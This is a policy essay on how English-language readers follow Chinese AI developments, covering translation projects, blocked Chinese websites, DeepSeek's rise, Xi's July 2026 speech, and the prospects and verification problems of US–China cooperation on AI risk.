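Much of the expert debate takes place on WeChat. Eight of the nine outside articles linked in one May 2026 issue of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* were on WeChat, including a commentary from the People's Daily. Anyone with a link can usually open the article in an ordinary browser and run it through a translator. But search engines outside WeChat find few of these articles, so English readers depend on someone who follows the relevant accounts to find them.

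### The translators

A handful of organisations do most of the specialist translation and analysis.

| Project | What it publishes | Funding | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina, Stanford University | Translations and analysis of technology policy | Mainly the Ford Foundation | Forum on Xi's speech, July 2026 |
| CSET, Georgetown University | Translations of policy documents and standards | Philanthropy, starting with $55 million from Open Philanthropy | The 2025 Politburo session and the standard for service registration |
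| ChinAI | Translations of Chinese articles, chosen by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding | Voluntary subscriptions | 12 issues from early March to early June 2026 |
| ChinaTalk | Newsletter and podcast with interviews and translations | Partly paid subscriptions | Analysis of Chinese labs' closed models, April 2026 |
| Concordia AI, Beijing | English reports and a newsletter on AI safety in China | No government money, by its own account | Report on AI safety in China, 2025 |

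DigiChina has published since 2017 and had earlier support from an AI ethics fund run by Harvard and MIT. Ding gives all ChinAI readers the same content and asks those who can afford it to pay. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* compares this to tipping.

Some useful sources have shut down. The China Project, a New York news site, closed in November 2023 when it ran out of money. MacroPolo, the think tank that tracked where leading AI researchers worked, closed in 2024.

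DigiChina and CSET mainly translate government documents, which have an obvious audience in Washington. Readers of English therefore probably see more of the Chinese state's plans than of disputes between companies, and may overestimate how closely the state directs the industry. ChinAI partly corrects for this by translating journalists, investors and engineers.

### Websites and databases that foreigners can't open

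For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), the Leiden researcher Vincent Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half did not work from abroad. About 10 percent deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures came from slow international links and poor infrastructure, so the problem is largely neglect.

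The deliberate blocking was concentrated in a small number of provinces and cities. Brussee concludes that local officials are responding in their own ways to pressure from above over cybersecurity, without a coordinated national policy. This makes local AI subsidies and rules harder for foreigners to track than national ones. Many of these websites belong to local offices that publish nothing about AI, so foreigners haven't necessarily lost half of all Chinese AI documents.

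Chinese officials worry that foreigners will combine harmless documents into something sensitive. In 2022 the State Council told government bodies to guard against this. The same year, the UN human rights office used Chinese government websites in a report on Xinjiang. Chinese authorities took several of the sources offline and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. The United States has also begun to block users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military websites.

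Foreign universities had a similar problem with CNKI, China's main academic database. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here’s why* (2023) reports that the University of California, San Diego, told staff and students they would lose access to five CNKI databases on 1 April 2023. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) lists theses, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks among the losses, though researchers found ways to keep working. Access began to return in mid-March 2024, and the University of California was expected to regain all of it, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*.

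Company records are also hard to get from outside China. Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies, and Wind, a financial data service, cut foreign access in 2022 and 2023. Other services require a Chinese phone number, which is tied to the owner's identity card. These records matter for AI because, for example, Anthropic needs to know who owns a company to enforce its ban on Chinese-owned customers.

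Chinese authorities also publish less than they used to, especially on technology policy, according to the Berlin think tank MERICS. This affects Chinese readers as much as foreign ones, so translation cannot make up for it.

### Foreign correspondents

China expelled at least 18 correspondents for American newspapers in 2020. The foreign correspondents who remain work under growing pressure. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China surveyed 89 journalists in February and March 2026 for its *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 64 percent said police or other officials had obstructed them, and 77 percent said sources had declined interviews because they were not allowed to talk to foreign media. Almost half said that new subjects, including emerging technologies, had become more sensitive over the past year.

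Journalists who had run into trouble may have been more likely to answer the survey. It measures working conditions, not the number of correspondents, so it can't show whether that number is still falling. But a source's refusal to talk particularly harms coverage of AI companies, because reporters can't get an engineer's account of a failed training run from a technical report.

### What machine translation has solved

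Specialists now use machine translation for work they once did by hand or left undone. For the ChinaTalk issue *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated notes from a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors, using machine translation for 31 of the technical points. In July 2026 the newsletter Sinocism used Claude to translate Xi's speech *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), then edited the translation.

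The machine translation is sometimes closer to the Chinese than the official one. At one point Xi asks how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and Claude translates the question in much the same way. In the official English, he asks how to tackle ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which loses the suggestion that governance may be falling behind.

Official translations can also leave things out. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the Chinese and English versions of a 2025 Chinese AI safety framework. The Chinese text used the term "secondary risks" for harm that follows when people misuse AI, but the official English translation omitted it. Someone who had read only the English might have thought the term was new when Xi used it in July 2026.

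A translation program can't help with a page that won't open or an article that nobody has found. It also doesn't show when a sentence is a standard formula that officials have repeated for years. Current models can often explain such formulas, but the reader has to think to ask. These judgements rest on specialists' experience and comparisons of single sentences, which don't show how often machines mistranslate Chinese policy documents.

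### DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 came as a shock in the United States in January 2025, although readers could already find plenty about the company in both English and Chinese.

| Date | What appeared | Language |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The news site 36Kr interviews DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about building language models | Chinese |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V2 and a paper on its design | English |
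| June 2024 | Bloomberg mentions DeepSeek's new coding model | English |
| July 2024 | 36Kr interviews Liang again | Chinese |
| November 2024 | ChinaTalk translates the second interview | English |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | English |

The papers explained how the models worked, but readers could learn more about the company from Liang's interview with 36Kr. He said that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips rather than money, that it would stay open source, and that everyone on the V2 team had come from within China. Two months before R1, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". That is the best evidence that specialist newsletters gave useful warning, though a fair test would also count the labs they praised that did not succeed.

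Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* looks in Chinese sources for earlier signs of DeepSeek's rise. One is that the government certified a DeepSeek affiliate as a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023. That could not have helped anyone pick out DeepSeek, because 8,463 companies in Zhejiang, its home province, received the certificate in 2020 alone. A better sign was that DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had spent more than 1 billion yuan on computing clusters by 2021, which few hedge funds would do.

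People who read Chinese did not necessarily foresee DeepSeek's rise either. Schneider and colleagues report that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. This is hard to reconcile with events in May 2024, when the low price of DeepSeek's V2 model led ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to cut their prices. Perhaps the Chinese industry knew DeepSeek as a cheap supplier but did not yet see it as a rival to OpenAI.

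DeepSeek was apparently unknown in Washington. From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* quotes a writer who never heard anyone there mention the company in 2024. That is one person's recollection, but it fits the general surprise. Language can't have been the main barrier, since the papers were free and in English. Institutional Investor blames American confidence that money and export controls would preserve a long lead, which is a plausible opinion. A quicker translation of the interview would mostly have helped people who were already paying attention.

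Western observers have also made the opposite mistake of overrating Chinese AI. Ding (2019) argued in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that they did so consistently because few looked at companies' technical work. A Chinese investor's essay, based on interviews with Tencent insiders, described customer data scattered among rival departments and "pitifully few" engineers dedicated to improving algorithms. At the time, English headlines were about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley.

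### Xi's speech of July 2026

Anyone could read *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). The first of Xi's four points included a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. Near the end, Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control".

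Many foreign readers wanted to know whether China would keep allowing its labs to publish their best models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models. The official text of his speech contains no such vow, although it does contrast China's openness with the conduct of unnamed countries that put their own security above others'.

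Webster, who edits DigiChina, disagrees that one line settled the matter. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security. Xi said in 2014 that each depends on the other, and the 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to giving both equal weight. Webster thinks Beijing supports open models but hasn't decided how much control it wants over them.

Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the speech with earlier ones. A 2023 Chinese initiative on AI governance had an almost identical line on open source, so its reappearance meant only that the policy had not changed. Sheehan had expected the speech to endorse open source more strongly if Beijing were fully committed to it. The speech's conclusion began with a classical saying about adapting to circumstances, which Sheehan tentatively took as a hint that the policy could change.

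"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Chinese officials have used "control" to mean the state's hold over technology, people's ability to govern AI, and the reliable operation of industrial machinery. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that Xi's remarks at the conference were his first known mention of the loss-of-control risk specific to AI. But Arcesati doubts that they show concern about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, which is what many Western safety researchers mean by the phrase.

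Other specialists gave the open-source line more weight. In *Regulating open source* (2026), Trivium China read it as a reaffirmed commitment but also expected more regulation. These analysts had the same speech in both languages, so their disagreement comes from judgement, not translation. Events have so far supported Webster and Sheehan, since Beijing did not stop the release of Kimi K3's weights but later proposed tighter export rules.

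### One word for safety and security

Chinese generally uses one word, 安全 (ānquán), for both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish the two, using "safety" for preventing a system from causing harm, including by accident, and "security" for protecting it from attackers or protecting a country from its enemies.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全, which can mean either. When Xi asked how to ensure 安全 once algorithms take part in decisions, the official English translation used "security" and Claude's used "safety". Sheehan observes that the English versions of Chinese AI policy documents switch between the two without much logic. A reader who searches official translations for "safety" could miss much of what Chinese officials have written about it.

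Either word can also mislead. "Security" may make a sentence about unreliable software look like one about national defence. "Safety" may suggest that Chinese officials share a Western researcher's worries when they mean something else. For instance, readers could take Xi's call for AI emergency response systems as a plan for a model that escapes human control, but Sheehan cautions that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about prohibited content.

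Even an unambiguous translation can mislead. 网络安全 means "cybersecurity", but Brussee shows that Chinese officials also apply it to public opinion and ideology. One local government document from 2022 treated wording errors as a sign of weak cybersecurity defences. This broader usage explains why the standard that makes chatbots avoid political content has a title beginning *Cybersecurity Technology*.

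Specialists also make translation mistakes. Sheehan's notes translate the formula 发展与安全并重 as "equal emphasis on safety and security", but its first word means "development". The official English has the same two nouns and also drops the idea of equal emphasis. Webster's version, equal emphasis on development and security, keeps the tension the formula is about. For readers who don't know Chinese, the safest translations are those that print the original term beside the English. Diplomats face the same choice of words in any joint text, such as the US–China agreement of September 2026.

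### How closely China reads the West

Chinese readers seem to follow American AI much more closely than Americans follow Chinese AI. Ding wrote in 2019 that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western developments within a day or two, but this was a translator's impression, given without figures. Citation counts can't show whether Chinese readers follow more closely, because researchers in both countries publish mainly in English.

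The introduction to 36Kr's July 2024 interview with Liang quoted three Western assessments of DeepSeek's V2, including one from Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark. Chinese readers could therefore learn what American specialists thought of DeepSeek about four months before readers of English could read Liang's own account in ChinaTalk's translation.

The simplest explanation is that Chinese researchers need English to do their jobs, while American researchers can have successful careers without Chinese. China's internet filters block at least 311,000 foreign domains, which makes reading work in English harder, but researchers can use mirror sites and VPNs.

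Chinese readers still can't learn what American companies don't publish. Liang complained that Chinese chip projects had only "second-hand information" about where the technology was going, because Nvidia develops its plans with a community of Western companies.

It is harder to establish how much officials in China read in English, but they do pay attention to foreigners who read Chinese. In 2018 the website of China's state secrets agency carried an analysis of how foreign intelligence services and investigators such as the Bellingcat group gather information from public sources.

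## Can China and the United States coordinate on AI risk?

China and the United States have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to limit what their labs build or publish. Both have an interest in going further, since criminals anywhere can use a model that helps with hacking. How far they can go depends partly on how much each side can find out about the other's models.

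### Official contact before September 2026

In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 26 others and the EU. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and called for cooperation on research. On the second day, some governments and companies made a separate arrangement to work together on testing new models, but China did not join.

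American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

The most specific commitment came that November, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or provide a way to verify it. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing.

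Contact resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. But *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed there to start AI safety talks. In July, China's foreign ministry referred to an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders.

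### Two accounts of one agreement

The first session under Trump took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held within those negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

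Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and each government published its own account of what they agreed. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as Stan reports it, with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
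| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Asked about this by a reporter on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept using "artificial intelligence" and did not confirm that China had adopted the new name.

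The two texts probably have the same scope, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If officials read it that way, the American text would not cover a criminal using an ordinary model to attack a bank.

The lack of a definition of "incident" matters more. The term could cover a cyberattack, the theft of a model's weights, a model acting outside its developer's control or a fault in a military system. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. In mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

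Governments have written clearer rules for reporting nuclear accidents. Five months after Chernobyl in 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification, which both China and the United States later joined. It applies when a radioactive release could affect another country's safety, and it lists what the country where the accident happened must report, including the time, place and likely cause. An AI agreement could use a similar list, but the use of AI in a cyberattack is harder to recognise than a nuclear accident, because the victim may not know that the attacker used a model.

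The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. The former officials in Chow's article give a different reason, that talks would show Washington more of China's advances and weaknesses. Even a country well ahead would want to know about a dangerous accident abroad.

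### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set out more detailed plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

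After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

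The White House had promised only an "exchange" by November, so it could count the leaders' conversation as one. Xinhua had announced a "round" of dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials. Officials may have held such a meeting without publicizing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The military commitment, as Bessent described it, is broader than the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets produced by software is "involved", but may not have exercised much judgement. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

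### The United Nations and the summits

In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The American position had changed by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes American and Chinese scientists, who serve as individuals. It summarises research and cannot make a company open a model for inspection.

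The series of summits that began at Bletchley has not become a negotiating forum either. China signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States both signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which contained only voluntary measures. China leads WAICO and the United States leads Pax Silica, and neither country belongs to the other's group.

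### China and the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute after Bletchley, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI respectively. In November 2024 they joined institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea in an international network. China is not a member of the network, which has since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

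China set up its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in international discussions. Britain's institute, by contrast, has its own technical staff and often tests American models before release.

China's absence from the network matters most for test methods. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, network members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, to see how evaluators' methods affected the results. Chinese institutes could have contributed to such work without seeing anyone's unreleased model. Singapore has good relations with both governments, so it might be able to arrange a similar exercise that includes Chinese institutes.

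### What is known about the dangers of Chinese models

The preliminary British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 illustrates what the institutes can establish. It rated the model's hacking ability well below that of the leading American models, based partly on a simulated attack on a company network. A simulation can't show how often the model would succeed against a real company whose staff were responding to the attack.

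CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, also found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview at attacking browser software. The House committees' November report included a more alarming finding from an American developer, that a newer Z.ai model could match Mythos Preview. The developer may well be right, but it competes with Z.ai, so a government test using the same method would be stronger evidence.

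The attacker who breached South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a DeepSeek model. This doesn't show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government took part, and the attacker might have succeeded with another open-weight model.

The South Korean case shows a weakness in the planned channel. The victims were in a third country, so Beijing and Washington might not have been the first to know about the attack. South Korea could warn Washington through the network of institutes it belongs to, but it would need another way to reach Beijing. DeepSeek could not have cut off the attacker if the model was running on someone else's computers.

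### Safety frameworks on the two sides

Several Western labs publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards needed at each level. Chinese documents cover many of the same dangers, but the one that most directly governs whether a chatbot can launch in China is mainly about what the chatbot says.

| Document | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
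| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Regular public risk reports and planned safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Stronger security and limits on release |
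| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Weapons, hacking, persuasion, loss of control | Restricted use above a "yellow line", suspension above a "red line" |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Misuse, faults, weapons knowledge, loss of control | Advice to developers and agencies |
| China's standard for service registration (2025) | 31 risks in training data and answers | A model that fails may not get registered |

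The Shanghai framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to Western frameworks. The laboratory behind it tested Chinese and Western models in 2025 and reported that none had crossed a red line. However, the laboratory is state-backed, and its thresholds do not bind Alibaba or Moonshot.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework with risk thresholds by February 2025. When the evaluator METR compared 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, none came from Z.ai or any other Chinese lab. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to test their models for safety and tell the public more about them, but the pledge did not set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

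Safety grades differ among American companies as well as between American and Chinese ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. Such grades favour companies that publish long documents in English. They are weaker evidence of how carefully a company behaves when a release is late.

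A framework also does not bind people who use a lab's weights. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek described R1's built-in safety as moderate and reported better results with the filtering system from its own service. That filter does not come with the weights, and a user can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into the model. An agreement that requires developers to make their models refuse dangerous requests would therefore mainly affect people who use the models through an official service.

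### Who can test whose models?

Separation could leave each government unsure what the other side's models can do. For published models, this is much less of a problem for American officials than for Chinese officials. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai, which a Chinese institute can't do with Claude or GPT.

Open weights therefore weaken the argument that division leaves Washington ignorant, and they could also support cooperation. Chinese and American institutes could both download GLM-5.2, confirm that their files have the same hash, run the same harmless test and compare scores. Because the model would be identical, any difference in scores would have to come from the test procedure. This exercise would make later results on secret models easier to interpret, without either side having to reveal anything about those models.

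Published weights don't show what data the lab used or what its unreleased models can do. If more Chinese flagships stay closed, as Qwen4-Max has, the American advantage will shrink. Meanwhile, Beijing has to judge models such as Mythos from what Anthropic and Western governments publish, which may be one reason Mythos worried Chinese officials.

The two governments also test for different things. A Chinese chatbot can pass the registration tests without anyone measuring whether it can plan a cyberattack, while CAISI publishes hacking scores and measures agreement with Party narratives. If each side declared its models safe, they might mean very different things. The Chinese word 安全 adds to the confusion because it can mean either safety or security.

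### The fear of falling behind

Even with good information about current models, each side may worry that the other will use a delay to get ahead. Suppose that two countries could each hold back their next model for three months of extra testing. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both wait. A country that waits alone gets 0, while one that goes ahead gets 2 whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other country waits, waiting is worthwhile when:

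3*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/3

The numbers are invented, but they show how separation could do harm. Both countries would prefer to wait together, but neither will wait unless it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. Less contact probably lowers that confidence, while talks and shared tests could raise it enough for both to wait.

Now suppose a country gets 4 by going ahead while the other waits. Each is then better off going ahead whatever it believes about the other, so more information won't help. They would need an agreement with some penalty for breaking it. Much of the disagreement about US–China talks is about which case is more realistic. Someone who thinks the winner of the race will gain a decisive advantage will see a very large benefit in going ahead alone.

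Labs respond to competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models when its safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors were not making the same commitment. Both companies' closest competitors are American, so reconciliation with China would not remove the pressure, though it would remove a common argument against regulating American labs.

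A joint delay would also favour whoever is ahead. Chinese officials could see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve the American lead, particularly when it comes alongside new chip controls. The United States announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American officials, by contrast, worry that Chinese labs would use the delay to catch up.

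### What earlier rivals managed

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several limited agreements while they were competing much more dangerously than Washington and Beijing are now. They opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding. The same year they limited some nuclear weapons and promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to count the other's missiles.

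The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests shows how verification can shape an agreement. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory.

China and the United States have had less success with crisis communication. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail the same way if officials fear that answering would amount to admitting fault. The two countries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

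The comparison with arms control is limited because governments owned the missiles and satellites could photograph the silos, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and can copy them in minutes. The precedents are more useful for deciding what to include in an AI agreement than for predicting whether the two governments will reach one.

### Agreements that need little trust, and those that need checks

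The forms of cooperation in the table require very different amounts of access to the other side.

| Form of cooperation | What each side reveals | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Procedures and scoring rules | By running them on its own models |
| Incident notices | What went wrong and who may be at risk | Partly, by examining its own networks |
| No publication of weights above an agreed danger level | Test results before release | Publication is visible, but checking the results needs access to the model |
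| Human approval of major military actions | Little, unless it opens its command procedures | Hardly at all |
| A limit on the size of training runs | Number, location and use of chips | By inspecting or monitoring data centres |

Sharing test methods requires the least trust, because a government can use a good method whatever it thinks of the country that supplied it. But a detailed test of biological or hacking skill can teach a reader something dangerous, and a lab can train its model on published questions. To reduce these risks, the two sides could share the procedure and each write its own questions.

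An incident notice is also useful without much trust if it contains something the recipient can check. A warning that attackers are exploiting a particular fault lets engineers look for that fault in their own systems. But a government can't easily tell when the other side has failed to report an incident, and an honest report may reveal a weakness. The two governments are therefore more likely to use the channel to report criminals who threaten both countries than to report an accident in a secret military project.

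A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be partly verifiable, because anyone could download weights that a lab released in violation of it. By then, however, nobody could reliably recall the copies. It would be harder for the two sides to agree, before release, on which abilities are too dangerous and to trust each other's measurements. They might accept tests by a third country, or let foreign experts test a model through an API without seeing its weights.

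A limit on training is the hardest to check, because a lab can train a model without releasing it. Inspectors could start with the computation a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using would take about eight weeks to do this at a third of their maximum speed, which matches the company's account of roughly two months. An inspector who knew how many chips a lab had used, and for how long, could therefore tell whether the lab's declaration was plausible.

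If a treaty set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, the same cluster would need more than four years to reach it. A lab that wanted to break the limit in three months would need about 39,000 chips of this kind, which would be hard to hide from inspectors with access to power records and data centres. But the lab could spread the work across several sites, so inspectors would need to see how labs used their chips as well as count them. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better training methods would steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

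The division in hardware makes such a limit harder to verify. American officials can learn something about China's capacity from Nvidia's sales and from the new licences for rented chips, but they have no comparable records of Huawei's sales. As Chinese data centres switch from Nvidia to domestic chips, American officials have to rely more on what the Chinese government is willing to declare.
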